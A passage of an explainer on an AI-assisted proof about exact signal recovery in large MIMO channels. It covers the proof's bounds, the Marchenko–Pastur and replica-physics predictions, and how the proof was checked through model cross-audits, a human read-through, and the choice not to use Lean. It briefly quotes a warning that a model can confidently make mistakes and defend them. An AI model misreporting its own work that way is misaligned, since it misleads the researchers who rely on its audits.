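Boaz Nadler pointed out to Papailiopoulos that random-matrix theory predicts the more accurate value. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of HᵀH/N on large random channels, gives (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/(2ρ) for the trace divided by N, exactly the solution of the self-consistent equation. But the usual form of the law keeps ρ fixed while N grows. When ρ grows too, the trace depends increasingly on the smallest eigenvalues, which that form doesn't describe precisely enough. The row-by-row argument avoids this problem.

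### How many wrong bits are left

The last step is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average A exceeds a level T with probability at most A/T. Here the quantity is the total squared error, with an average of at most 2N/√(log N). Setting T = N/(log N)^(1/4) gives

P(more than N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits) ≤ 2/(log N)^(1/4)

after rounding the number of bits up to a whole number. The power 1/4 shares the available factor of √(log N) equally between the two sides. A smaller limit on the wrong bits would have meant a weaker bound on the probability. Papailiopoulos calls his choice "deliberately loose", since a tighter limit would not improve the final theorem.

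The limit on wrong bits grows with N, and so does the actual number. For a rough estimate, treat the error in each entry of b as Gaussian. The entry is then the true bit shrunk by a factor of 1 − u, plus noise of variance u(1 − u), and its sign is wrong with probability Q(√((1 − u)/u)). At the ML threshold this gives:

| Bits in the message (N) | SNR (2 log N) | Share of bits wrong | Number of bits wrong |
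|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 3.6% | 36 |
| 1 million | 27.6 | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| 1 billion | 41.4 | 0.7% | 7 million |

LMMSE alone is therefore far from exact block recovery at this SNR. It doesn't need to achieve that, because bit flipping depends on the share of wrong bits rather than their number. Papailiopoulos proves that the search works in a region around the true message that grows with N and extends to four times the number of wrong bits allowed in the first guess. The probability of a bad first guess is added to the other failure probabilities only once, however many flips follow.

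The bound on that chance, 2/(log N)^(1/4), shrinks extremely slowly as N grows. It falls below 1 only when N exceeds e¹⁶, or about 9 million. For shorter messages it is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The limit on wrong bits is uninformative there too, because it allows more than half the bits to be wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. For the bound on the failure probability to fall below 10%, N would have to exceed e^160,000.

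These numbers are the proof's bound, not the detector's actual performance. Markov's inequality uses only the average squared error, so the bound has to hold for the worst distribution with that average. By the rough estimate above, the first guess for a 1,000-bit message already gets about 96% of the bits right.

Close relatives of the detector also do well in simulations at far smaller sizes. In *Large MIMO Detection*, Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues (2008) tested a version that checks the bits in turn instead of looking for the best flip. With 400 antennas at each end, it got one bit in a thousand wrong at an SNR of about 7 dB, which is almost as good as a link without interference. The average number of search steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of antennas.

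Vardhan and colleagues found that, with hundreds of antennas, the search ended with almost the same error rate whether it started from LMMSE, from undoing the channel without a penalty, or from the signs of Hᵀy, which require no matrix inversion. The proof relies on an accurate first guess, but the search may work without one in practice. However, their test was easier than exact recovery. At one wrong bit in a thousand, about a third of 400-bit messages would still contain an error if the errors were independent.

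The detector is less effective in small systems. Mohammed and colleagues found that performance at first got worse as they added antennas, up to about ten, and they had no theoretical explanation. *Sequential Likelihood Ascent Search Detector for Massive MIMO Systems* (Silva, Marinello Filho and Abrão, 2018) reports that, with 32 antennas at each end, changing the threshold for accepting a flip achieved an error rate of one in a thousand with 5 dB less SNR than the standard rule needed. The standard rule was therefore still far from the best possible at that size.

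## Why bit flipping then finds the exact message, and why weaker signals defeat every detector

Greedy bit flipping has to correct every bit that LMMSE gets wrong. This is hard to prove because, as described earlier, the search path depends on the same channel and noise as the cost.

This dependence matters even for one-bit errors. For a message of 1,000 bits at an SNR of 9.5, a particular one-bit neighbour has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting better than the true message. But there are 1,000 such neighbours, so on average one of them does fit better, and a search for better fits tends to end up there. A bound for a fixed candidate is therefore of little use for the candidate that the search finds.

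### Covering every nearby message at once

Papailiopoulos avoids the problem by proving bounds that hold for all the messages near the true one at the same time, so they hold for the ones the search visits, whatever path it takes.

The main tool is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. To use it, he needs the number of messages at each distance. The number with exactly k wrong bits is "N choose k", the number of ways to pick k positions out of N, and it is at most (eN/k)^k. For N = 1,000, there are 1,000 messages with one wrong bit, 499,500 with two and about 2.6 × 10²³ with ten. The probability of a failure at any given message has to shrink faster than these numbers grow.

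The bounds can't cover all 2^N messages, because some distant ones are probably local minima. Hassibi and colleagues exhaustively searched 100 random channels at each of several small sizes and found that the average number of local minima rose rapidly with N. They also constructed special channels with at least 2^(N/2) − 1 local minima. Papailiopoulos therefore limits his bounds to messages with at most 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits (rounded up), four times the number allowed in the first guess.

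### Two formulas for a set of wrong bits

Suppose the current message x has k wrong bits, and let S be the set of their positions. As before, it is enough to consider a true message made up entirely of +1s. Let s be the sum of the channel columns hᵢ over the positions in S. The misfit is then w + 2√(ρ/N) · s, and expanding its square gives the excess cost, the amount by which x costs more than the truth:

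f(x) − f(x*) = 4(ρ/N)‖s‖² + 4√(ρ/N) · wᵀs

The second formula adds up the gains from correcting each wrong bit separately:

sum of Δᵢ(x) over S = 4(ρ/N)(2‖s‖² − sum of ‖hᵢ‖² over S) + 4√(ρ/N) · wᵀs

A single gain is hard to control because it depends on how one column lines up with all the others in S. Summing the gains combines those terms into ‖s‖².

If *k* gains add up to at least *ak*, at least one of them is *a* or more, so some single flip lowers the cost by at least *a*. The detector flips the bit with the largest gain among all *N* bits, so its flip lowers the cost by at least that much. It may flip a different bit, even one that was already right.

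We can check this with the two-bit example from the previous section, where √(ρ/N) = 1, the columns are (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the noise is (0, −3). If both bits are wrong, s = (4, 1), so ‖s‖² = 17 and wᵀs = −3. The excess cost is 68 − 12 = 56, which matches the difference between the costs of 65 and 9 in the table. The total gain is 4 × (34 − 9) − 12 = 88, or an average of 44 per bit. Flipping the first bit gains 48, which is above the average, and flipping the second gains 40.

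The formulas are easier to read after dividing each ingredient by its natural size:

- α = ‖s‖²/(kN), the squared length of the column sum relative to its average.
- β = the average of ‖hᵢ‖²/N over S, the same thing for the individual columns.
- ν = wᵀs/(k√(ρN)), the effect of the noise.

They then become

excess cost = 4ρk(α + ν)

total gain = 4ρk(2α − β + ν)

On a typical channel, α and β are both close to 1, so both expressions are close to 4ρk(1 + ν). A wrong message therefore fits the received signal worse than the true message does, and flipping one of its bits improves the fit, under nearly the same condition, ν > −1. For a fixed set S, ν behaves like a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√(ρk), so −1 is √(ρk) standard deviations below its mean.

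### The outer region: many wrong bits

Papailiopoulos splits the ball into two regions. The outer region contains the messages with more than N/(log N)³ wrong bits, and rough bounds are enough there.

He first bounds the lengths. For one fixed set, α falls outside the range from 3/4 to 5/4 with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). The logarithm of the number of sets in the ball grows like N · log log N/(log N)^(1/4), which is eventually much smaller than N/128. So with probability tending to one, α lies in this range for every set in the ball. The ball includes sets containing a single bit, so β is also at most 5/4.

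Next comes the noise. Given these lengths, the probability that ν is larger than 1/8 in either direction, for one fixed set, is at most 2e^(−ρk/160). At ρ = 2 log N this equals 2e^(−k(log N)/80). In the outer region N/k is less than (log N)³, so the number of sets of size k is at most

(eN/k)^k ≤ e^(k(1 + 3 log log N))

Each extra wrong bit therefore adds 1 + 3 log log N to the exponent of the count and subtracts (log N)/80 from the exponent of the failure probability. For large enough N, the subtracted term is larger, and because k is also very large, the product of the count and the failure probability is tiny. There are fewer than N possible sizes k, so the sum over all of them is still tiny.

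With the worst allowed values, the formulas give an excess cost of at least 4ρk(3/4 − 1/8) = 2.5ρk and a total gain of at least 4ρk(3/2 − 5/4 − 1/8) = 0.5ρk. Every wrong message in the outer region therefore has a flip that lowers the cost by at least ρ/2.

### The inner region: the last few errors

The same bounds are too weak closer to the true message. With a single wrong bit, the rough noise bound fails with probability up to 2N^(−1/80), and summing this over all N one-bit neighbours gives a total far above one. In the inner region, where k runs from 1 to N/(log N)³, Papailiopoulos has to allow for noise that nearly cancels the signal and calculate exactly how often it cancels it completely.

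The probability of full cancellation for one fixed set is about Q(√(ρk)). Set ρ = c log N for some constant c. Apart from constant factors, the Gaussian tail is then

N^(−ck/2) / √(k log N)

There are at most N^k/k! sets of size k, so together they contribute about

N^(k(1 − c/2)) / (k! √(k log N))

If c is above 2, a negative power of N remains and the total goes to zero. If c is below 2, the power is positive and the bound diverges, starting with the k = 1 term. At c = 2 the powers of N cancel exactly, leaving 1/(k! √(k log N)) for each k. The factorials keep the sum over k finite, so the total shrinks like 1/√(log N), and the theorem can include the boundary ρ = 2 log N.

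Because the balance is exact, rough estimates of the lengths are not enough. If α could be as large as 5/4, the noise term would have a larger variance, and the tail would be N^(−0.8k) instead of N^(−k). Multiplying by the N^k sets would then give N^(0.2k), which grows without limit. Papailiopoulos therefore keeps α and β within δ = (log N)^(−5/4) of 1 and requires only that |ν| be at most 1 − 4δ. These tolerances multiply the bound for sets of size k by e^(9k/(log N)^(1/4)). For large N this factor is less than 2^k, and dividing by k! keeps the sum over k bounded. If the lengths stay within these limits, the probability that the noise bounds fail somewhere in the inner region is at most 2(e² − 1)/√(log N).

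The tighter control of the lengths explains where he draws the line between the regions. For one fixed set, α strays more than δ from 1 with probability at most

2e^(−N/(8(log N)^(5/2)))

This bound is weaker than the one for the outer region, so it can cover fewer sets. It works if the inner region ends at N/(log N)^a with a > 5/2, and he chose a = 3 for convenience.

| | Outer region | Inner region |
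|---|---|---|
| Wrong bits, k | More than N/(log N)³, up to 4N/(log N)^(1/4) | 1 to N/(log N)³ |
| α and β | Within 1/4 of 1 | Within δ of 1 |
| Size of ν | At most 1/8 | At most 1 − 4δ |
| Excess cost | 2.5ρk to 5.5ρk | 12δρk to 8ρk |
| Best available gain | At least ρ/2 | At least 4δρ |

The argument above assumes ρ = 2 log N. For a fixed channel and noise, ν shrinks like 1/√ρ, so bounds that hold at this SNR also hold at every higher one.

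### Why the search ends at the true message

The rest of the argument uses no probability. Papailiopoulos shows that the search must end at the true message for any channel and noise where the first guess is good enough and all the bounds above hold.

Every flip lowers the objective function, but it doesn't always correct an error. The flip with the largest gain can make a correct bit wrong, so the number of errors may go up along the way.

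Ignoring rounding, the first guess may have up to M = N/(log N)^(1/4) errors. A message in the ball with k errors has an excess cost of at most 8ρk, so the search starts at 8ρM or less. The edge of the ball is at 4M errors, in the outer region, where the excess cost is at least 2.5ρ × 4M = 10ρM. Each flip changes the number of errors by one, so the search would have to land on the edge before leaving the ball. It can't, because every flip lowers the cost and the edge costs more than the starting point. The radius has a factor of four to make the cost at the edge high enough for this argument.

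The search also cannot stop at a wrong message in the ball, because at least one bit flip there has a gain of at least 4δρ, which is at least 8/(log N)^(1/4). The detector stops only when no flip has a gain of 1/N or more, and 1/N is far smaller than this bound when N is large. At the true message, every flip has a negative gain, so the detector stops there.

That leaves the limit on the number of flips. The search has at most 8ρM of excess cost to lose, and each flip from a wrong message removes at least 4δρ. It therefore reaches the truth within about

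8ρM / (4δρ) = 2N log N

flips. The detector's limit of 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ is nearly three times as large, which leaves plenty of room for the rounding. The SNR cancels out, so the bound is the same for strong and weak signals.

The detector can therefore fail only if the first guess is bad or one of the uniform bounds fails, and the probability of each tends to zero.

### Below the threshold, a neighbour wins

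Part (b) of Theorem 2.1 covers weaker signals. Let s_N be any term that grows without limit, but more slowly than log N. It can grow as slowly as one likes. If

ρ ≤ 2 log N − log log N − s_N

then the probability that the true message is the best-fitting one tends to zero. Some one-bit neighbour fits better, and ML detection returns a wrong answer. As in part (a), the convergence is uniform over all messages and all SNRs in the range.

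The count of one-bit neighbours already suggested this, because the expected number that beat the truth grows without limit below that level. But a large expected number doesn't prove that such neighbours usually exist. The N comparisons all involve the same noise w, so they aren't independent, and a few rare draws of w could produce a huge number of winning neighbours while most draws produce none.

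Papailiopoulos deals with this by fixing the noise first. Each comparison then depends only on its own channel column, and the columns are independent. If each neighbour wins with probability p, the probability that none of them wins is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). The remaining step is to show that Np grows without limit.

For a fixed w, the part of a column that points along the noise is a standard Gaussian number g, and the neighbour wins when g falls below about −√ρ. To get a simple lower bound on p, Papailiopoulos counts only the values of g in a strip of width 1/√ρ just beyond that point. Across the strip, the Gaussian density drops by a factor of about e. The length of the column also matters and is not independent of g, so he subtracts the probability of an unusually long column, which is at most 2e^(−√N/8) and makes no difference for large N. At the upper end of the range,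 the result is that Np is at least about

e^(−1) · e^(s_N/2) / √(4π)

which grows with s_N, as required. Without the factor e^(−1), which comes from counting only the strip, this is also the approximate expected number of winning neighbours. It is about 3.4 when s_N is 5, and about 42 when s_N is 10. For lower SNRs no further work is necessary: a neighbour that wins at one SNR also wins at every lower one, given the same channel and noise.

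### Why no other detector does better

In an appendix, Papailiopoulos uses a standard argument to show that every other detector fails in this range, as ML detection does. Suppose the transmitter picks each of the 2^N messages with equal probability. ML detection then has the highest average success rate, and that rate tends to zero. Every other detector's average success rate must therefore tend to zero too, even if the detector uses randomness or has unlimited computing time. A detector's success rate on its worst message can't be higher than its average, so in the worst case it fails with probability tending to one.

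The restriction to the worst case is necessary because a detector that ignores the received signal and always outputs all +1s is right whenever the transmitter sends that message, even though it is wrong for every other message.

### The gap between the two boundaries

The detector provably works from 2 log N upwards, and every detector provably fails below 2 log N − log log N − s_N. The theorem does not cover the range in between. For a million bits, 2 log N is 27.6 and 2 log N − log log N is 25.0, a difference of about 0.4 dB before subtracting s_N. The ratio of the two boundaries tends to one as N grows.

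At exactly 2 log N − log log N, between the regimes of success and failure, the expected number of one-bit neighbours that beat the true message tends to 1/√(4π), or about 0.28. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, ML detection succeeds there about 75% of the time. Theorem 2.1 does not prove this estimate or establish whether bit flipping would match it.

The union bound in the inner region can't close the gap by itself. Lowering the SNR by log log N multiplies the bound for sets of size k by (log N)^(k/2), and the sum over k then grows without limit. The bound is too pessimistic because it counts the same failure many times. If one neighbour fits the received signal better than the true message does, many messages that combine its wrong bit with another wrong bit tend to fit better too.

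Hu and Lu did settle the corresponding question for the box relaxation. In the notation used here, when the SNR is

ρ = 4 log N − 2 log log N − 2 log(4π) + 4x

their decoder recovers every bit with a probability that tends to e^(−e^(−x)), a formula known as the Gumbel distribution. The probability therefore rises from 10% to 90% as the SNR increases by about 12, regardless of N. In their simulations, with 10,000 trials at each size, the Poisson law for the number of errors was already accurate at 200 bits.

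### How large N has to be for the written bounds

The bounds in Papailiopoulos's proof take hold only at absurdly large sizes. In the outer region, the failure probability beats the number of sets only if

(log N)/80 > 1 + 3 log log N

The two sides are equal when log N is about 1,891, which makes N about 10^821. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Other steps of the proof need even larger N. These figures come from putting numbers into the inequalities as he wrote them, ignoring rounding:

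| Step of the proof | Smallest log N | Smallest N |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outer region, counting alone | 1,891 | 10^821 |
| Noise in the outer region, with the margin he keeps for adding up the sizes | 4,160 | 10^1,807 |
| Noise in the inner region | 28,400 | 10^12,300 |
| Lengths in the inner region | 77,400 | 10^33,600 |
| Lengths in the whole ball | 2.7 × 10^14 | 10^(1.2 × 10^14) |

The last row is the most restrictive. The bound of 2e^(−N/128) can cover all the sets in the ball only if the ball's radius is at most about 0.1% of the bits. The radius is a share 4/(log N)^(1/4) of the message, which falls so slowly as N grows that it drops below 100% only once N exceeds 10^111.

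None of this is a problem for the theorem, which concerns the limit of large N, and Papailiopoulos did not try to keep the constants small. He notes that the first guess is good enough for a smaller radius, closer to N/√(log N). If we allow a 10% chance of a bad first guess, using that radius would by itself reduce the log N in the last row from 270 trillion to about 7 billion. That is still far beyond any real system, but the size of the drop shows how much of the original number comes from the way the proof is written.

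Despite these figures, the detector may still work at practical sizes, because the inequalities are sufficient for success but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary. They impose conditions on every message in the ball, while an actual search visits very few of those messages.

The paper contains no simulations, so the evidence at realistic sizes comes from older tests of nearly the same detector. Those tests measured the share of wrong bits. Mohammed and colleagues found that performance came near its large-system limit at a few hundred dimensions. They point out that a link with 16 antennas at each end can reach 512 dimensions by spreading its symbols over time.

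## How the proof was checked without a proof-checking program

GPT-5.6 audited Fable 5's argument, and both models rewrote it until Papailiopoulos could follow it. He then read it from start to end. Colleagues and outside experts commented between the August announcement and the version he posted in September. These checks catch different kinds of error, and together they were enough to establish the theorem. Papailiopoulos published no simulation of the detector and no formal proof that a computer could check.

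### One model audits the other

A model can recompute every constant in a long proof and test whether each borrowed inequality applies, without tiring. It makes sense to use a different model from the one that wrote the proof. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warned that GPT-5 "can confidently make mistakes, ardently defend them". GPT-5.6 is a later model, but the warning is a good reason not to rely on any model alone to check its own work.

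A second model helps less if both models tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each model misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. Both will miss it only 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same errors.

The two models could plausibly miss the same errors, because they probably learned from much of the same literature. That literature includes the 2008 theorem of Mohammed and colleagues, whose proof treats the search's output as if it were fixed in advance. If both models had learned this step as standard, one could write it into a new proof and the other could accept it.

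GPT-5.6 also filled the gaps it found, so its repairs needed checking. Fable 5 worked on the repaired text during the days spent simplifying the proof, but 量子位 does not mention a separate audit of the repairs.

### Rewriting as a check

Simplifying a proof tests it. If a model derives the same bound by a shorter route, that is further evidence that the bound is correct, while a step that nobody can restate without an obscure tool deserves a closer look.

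Simplification also reduced what a reader has to take on trust. Papailiopoulos lists seven outside ingredients before the proof begins:

- Markov's inequality
- McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no single input matters much
- the union bound
- a bound on the number of subsets of a given size
- tail bounds for Gaussian variables and for sums of their squares
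- a lower-tail bound for Gaussian quadratic forms, such as the aᵢB₋ᵢaᵢᵀ in the LMMSE argument
- a formula for how a matrix inverse changes when one row returns

All of these are standard results. A reader who accepts them can check the rest with algebra, counting and elementary probability.

Some sentences in the paper look like leftovers from this process. One explains what "for all sufficiently large N" means, and another points out that the logarithm of the number of sets "is not a logarithm applied to a set". A specialist wouldn't need either explanation, so they were probably written to answer questions that Papailiopoulos asked or was likely to ask.

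Rewriting has two drawbacks as a check. Each rewrite can introduce new mistakes, so GPT-5.6's audit of an early draft doesn't cover the final text. And if two models keep rewriting an argument until one particular reader is satisfied, the result may persuade him without being right. Using elementary steps reduces the second risk, because it is hard to hide a gap in a line that the reader can recalculate.

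### Reading it line by line

Much of the reading is routine. In the inner region, for example, with δ = (log N)^(−5/4), the proof uses the identity

(1 − 4δ)² / (1 + δ) = 1 − 9δ + 25δ²/(1 + δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + δ gives 1 − 8δ + 16δ² on each side, so the line is correct.

A mistake here might not have mattered much. If the 9 should have been a 90, the bound for sets of k wrong bits would have had the factor e^(90k/(log N)^(1/4)) instead of e^(9k/(log N)^(1/4)). The theorem would still hold, because both factors are harmless for large enough N.

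Other choices are also flexible. The tolerance δ could be (log N)^(−b) for any 1 ≤ b < 3/2, and Papailiopoulos took b = 5/4 because it is the midpoint. The exception is the step where the N^k in the number of messages cancels the N^(−k) in the failure probability. He calls it "the only place where the constant two is used sharply". An error in the exponent there could change the threshold, so a reader with little time should start with that step.

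Papailiopoulos had known the question since 2009, so he could also tell whether the theorem answered it. A model asked to audit a proof normally compares it with the statement it is given, so it can miss a correct proof of the wrong statement.

His reading had the weaknesses of any author's check. He was one person going through about 35 pages, he wanted the result to be true, and the explanations that guided him came from the models whose work he was checking.

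### What other people checked

Jy-yong Sohn read an early draft, but Papailiopoulos doesn't say that anyone else verified the whole proof. The AMP specialists' public comments were about novelty.

Boaz Nadler pointed out a random-matrix formula that gives a separate way to calculate the average squared error of LMMSE, which one step of the proof bounds. The formula predicts about 0.7N/√(log N), which is below the proved upper limit of 2N/√(log N) and so consistent with it. If the limit had been below the prediction, one of them would have needed correcting.

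Hu and Lu supported their theorem on the box relaxation with simulations. Adding a simulation to the new paper would have taken little computing time. For 1,000 bits, one run of its detector takes on the order of a billion operations, so an ordinary desktop computer could finish 10,000 runs, about 10 trillion operations, in an hour or so.

At an SNR of 13.8, some message that differs from the true one in a single bit fits the received signal better about 10% of the time, so even ML detection fails at least that often. A failure rate close to 10% for the fast detector would have been good evidence that it already works at practical sizes. A much higher rate could have revealed a wrong sign or scale factor in the written formulas, but it would not have refuted the theorem, which is about the limit of large N.

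As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a correction, an independent second proof or a formal version.

### Why he declined Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. By August 2026, AI proofs often came with Lean versions. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had released them for its ten new results.

Papailiopoulos decided against using a proof-checking program because he doesn't know Lean, according to 量子位. Someone would have had to translate the proof into Lean, and he couldn't have spotted any mistakes in the translation.

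Translation does introduce mistakes, and 量子位's explanation of the theorem contains one that only someone who can read both versions would notice. It says that each flip lowers the cost by at least some amount that does not shrink to zero as N grows. Near the true message, at ρ = 2 log N, the paper guarantees a decrease of at least 8/(log N)^(1/4), which does shrink to zero, though very slowly.

In Lean, however, a mistranslated proof is much less dangerous than a mistranslated theorem. If a step of the formal proof is wrong, Lean rejects it. If the translator accidentally writes a different but valid argument, the theorem is still proved. The reader therefore has to check only the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and whether the proof relies on extra assumptions or on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

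For some theorems this is easy. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line about whole numbers, although its proof is enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* recounts how Claude wrote a Lean proof in about eleven days in August 2026. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders. Someone who can read the one-line statement and trusts Lean doesn't need to read the proof.

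Other statements take more skill to read. A public Lean leaderboard for AI systems displays formal statements separately from their proofs. One of them, about a type of algebraic number, starts with a field K, followed by conditions in square brackets that K is a number field and a cyclotomic extension of the rationals. A mathematician who has never used Lean might guess what most of this means, but would struggle to notice a missing condition.

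### What an audit of Theorem 2.1 would involve

The statement of Theorem 2.1 is about half a page long, and a formal version could go wrong in several ways that Lean would not detect.

In the channel model, the entries of H and w must be independent Gaussians with variance one, and the signal must be multiplied by √(ρ/N). If the translator wrote √ρ instead, the signal would be N times as powerful, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a far easier theorem.

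**The order of limits.** The recovery guarantee has this form:

*For every ε > 0 there is an N₀ such that, for every N ≥ N₀, every ρ ≥ 2 log N and every message, the detector fails with probability below ε.*

A small change in the order ruins it:

*For every ρ and every ε > 0 there is an N₀ such that, for every N ≥ N₀ with ρ ≥ 2 log N and every message, the detector fails with probability below ε.*

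In the second version, ρ is chosen before N₀, so N₀ can depend on it. If N₀ is larger than e^(ρ/2), then 2 log N is greater than ρ for every N ≥ N₀, and no case satisfies the condition. The statement is therefore vacuously true, even for a detector that guesses at random, and Lean would accept a proof of it a few lines long.

If the translator moved "every message and every SNR" inside the probability, the statement would mean that a single draw of the channel and noise works for all messages and SNRs at once, which Papailiopoulos explicitly does not claim. Averaging over random messages would look weaker, but it is equivalent on this channel because every message is equally hard to detect. An auditor would need to know about that symmetry to accept the change.

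**The running time** is probably the hardest part to formalise. Real numbers in Lean are abstract objects, and a function defined on them has no running time. The translator would have to define an idealised machine and list what it can do in one step. Papailiopoulos allows exact addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, comparison and calculation of √(ρ/N). If a careless definition also let the machine find the best-fitting message in one step, exhaustive search would count as fast.

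A statement that left out the running time and didn't name the detector would be too weak, because ML detection would satisfy it. A sensible compromise would be to define the two-step detector in Lean, prove there that it recovers the message within its limit on flips, and count the operations by hand, which takes only a paragraph in the paper.

Papailiopoulos's reason is therefore partly right. Without knowing Lean, he could have missed the change in the order of limits, and a formal proof of the wrong statement would have given him false confidence. But he would not have had to follow thousands of lines of formal proof. A colleague who knew Lean could have explained the statement and definitions to him, and he was the right person to judge whether they matched what he meant.

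AI tools could have done much of the translation. The link blog skybrian quotes a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, who had Fable and ChatGPT turn some classic papers into a single exposition, then gave it to Logos, which makes a formalisation tool. Malicious Lean code can run arbitrary commands on a computer, so the same mathematician ran another large AI-generated Lean project in a sandbox, a precaution a newcomer might not know to take.

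A formal proof would have protected Papailiopoulos against overlooking an error, but would not have helped him understand why the theorem is true. People can trust a Lean proof without reading it. Yuen proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's results in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the new proof is correct before studying it, partly because he has heard that a Lean version exists. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand an AI-verified proof of a century-old hypothesis. At least one reader understood Papailiopoulos's proof before he published it.

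### Disclosure and method

Sophie Huiberts, who works on mathematical optimisation, objected to a different omission in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* (November 2026). She argued that authors who say which model proved which lemma are "distributing credit" rather than describing a method.

She writes that mathematicians have rarely needed a methods section because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, talking at a whiteboard, thinking, and writing up the result. In her view, an author who has a model do much of the work is using a new method and should describe it, as scientists in other fields do. She compares the model to a telescope, which astronomers must understand to learn about planets. She thinks the description could easily fill a page.

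Her examples of what to report show how little the public record contains about the MIMO proof:

| What Huiberts would like to see | What is public about the MIMO proof |
|---|---|
| Models tried, number of runs, and share of runs that found the key ideas | Two models, each with one complete proof according to 量子位; no number of runs |
| Subscription, time, tokens and cost | Seven days, according to 量子位; no tokens or cost |
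| Prompts, hints and papers supplied | Papailiopoulos posed the problem and directed the simplification; no wording |
| Where the model says its ideas came from, and whether that is true | Citations of similar two-step methods; nothing on what the models drew on |
| What the model's version padded or left out | GPT-5.6 filled gaps, according to 量子位; no details |
| Raw transcripts | None |

The footnote would still satisfy most of the template that STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives its authors. In the template, authors name the tool, briefly describe how they used it, list the sections it affected and state that they verified everything. Huiberts criticises the template for calling this "AI methodology".

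She praises Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams for the detail they gave after an AI-assisted result on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. But they gave it outside the paper, and she would have preferred it inside. On a smaller scale, Papailiopoulos also gave more detail outside his paper, in an account retold by 量子位 that is fuller than his footnote.

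Some of the missing information may be impossible to recover. Only Papailiopoulos knows what he typed. Before the proof was published, anyone could have given GPT-5.6 the same problem many times and counted how often it succeeded, but a model that can search the web may now find the proof instead of deriving it.

One reply to Huiberts is that a proof people can read is itself the evidence for the theorem. If every line follows from the one before, the theorem is true whether the model needed one attempt or a thousand. Mathematicians don't report their failed attempts either, and nobody doubts their theorems for that reason.

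This is right about the theorem for anyone who reads the proof, but readers who rely on a model's audit instead have more reason to ask about the number of attempts. Suppose a model produces 100 proofs, of which one is correct, and an AI checker passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. About six proofs will pass, and five of them will be wrong. If 50 of the 100 were correct, roughly 52 would pass, and only two or three of those would be wrong. How strongly the checker's approval supports a proof therefore depends on the model's success rate, which Huiberts wants authors to report.

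Papailiopoulos's own reading of the proof largely removes this problem for the MIMO theorem. But a researcher deciding whether to try the same approach elsewhere would still want to know the success rate.

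## What experts said was new and what was already known

Some researchers had good reason to expect the answer long before 2026, although the University of Wisconsin-Madison ran a headline saying that the problem had stumped researchers for 25 years. Formulas from statistical physics, published in the early 2000s, already pointed to 2 log N as the SNR at which a fast detector should recover the whole message.

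Krzakala, Zdeborová and Montanari, the three AMP specialists who commented publicly on the result, all helped build that theory. Papailiopoulos cites Krzakala's article on X, "MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed", as a discussion of how the physics prediction relates to exact recovery. He doesn't quote any of the three, but he acknowledges the prediction in his paper as "genuine prior understanding, not merely a formal analogy".

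### The prediction from physics

Detection interests physicists because the least-squares cost has the same form as the energy of a magnet, a correspondence that Müller (2026), in *The Decoupling Principle*, writes out. Each bit plays the part of a spin, a tiny magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1). Expanding the cost gives

f(x) = ‖y‖² − 2√(ρ/N) · yᵀHx + (ρ/N) · xᵀHᵀHx

The last term couples every pair of spins, with a strength that depends on how much their two channel columns overlap. The middle term acts on each spin separately, like an external magnetic field. ML detection then means finding the state with the lowest energy.

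Physicists use the replica method to study large systems with random couplings. It calculates average behaviour from several copies of the system and then lets the number of copies go to zero, a step that has no general justification. Toshiyuki Tanaka applied it to multiuser detection in 2002, and Dongning Guo and Sergio Verdú extended it in 2005. Their work, like AMP's update rule, leads to a picture in which each bit behaves as if it had its own link with Gaussian noise of variance τ². Specialists call this link an effective scalar channel.

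Barbier, Krzakala, Macris and colleagues (2020) turned much of this into theorems. Under a technical condition, they proved the replica formulas for the smallest achievable average squared error and showed that AMP reaches this minimum outside a "hard phase". In a hard phase, the rule for updating τ² has a resting point where AMP gets stuck, even though an exhaustive method could achieve a lower error.

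Applying that rule to a 1,000-bit message at an SNR of 13.8, the ML threshold, shows no sign of a hard phase. At the start AMP knows nothing about the bits, so its average squared error is 1 and τ² is 1/13.8 + 1, or 1.07. From there the rule predicts:

| Round | Noise variance τ² | Expected wrong bits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 11 |
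| 5 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0.072 | 0.10 |

In the limit, only the channel noise is left, and the expected number of wrong bits, N · Q(√ρ), matches the earlier count of one-bit neighbours that fit the received signal better than the true message. The physics therefore predicts both the leading term of the threshold and its first correction, −log log N.

### Why the prediction was not a proof

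The theorems behind this table apply when the SNR stays fixed while N grows. At a fixed SNR of 13.8, about one bit in 10,000 is wrong however long the message is, which is about 100 errors in a million bits and 100,000 in a billion. At any fixed SNR, every detector eventually becomes almost certain to get at least one bit wrong as N grows. The AMP and replica theorems therefore describe a setting in which exact recovery, the event Papailiopoulos cares about, doesn't happen.

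For exact recovery, the SNR has to rise with N. Putting ρ = 2 log N into the fixed-SNR formula swaps the order of two limits, and the theorems don't establish how large the leftover error terms are. For example, the share of wrong bits could converge to Q(√ρ) even with √N extra wrong bits. In a million-bit message, that would be 1,000 extra errors, or 0.1% of the bits. This extra share goes to zero as N grows, so the theorem about averages would still hold even if exact recovery failed every time.

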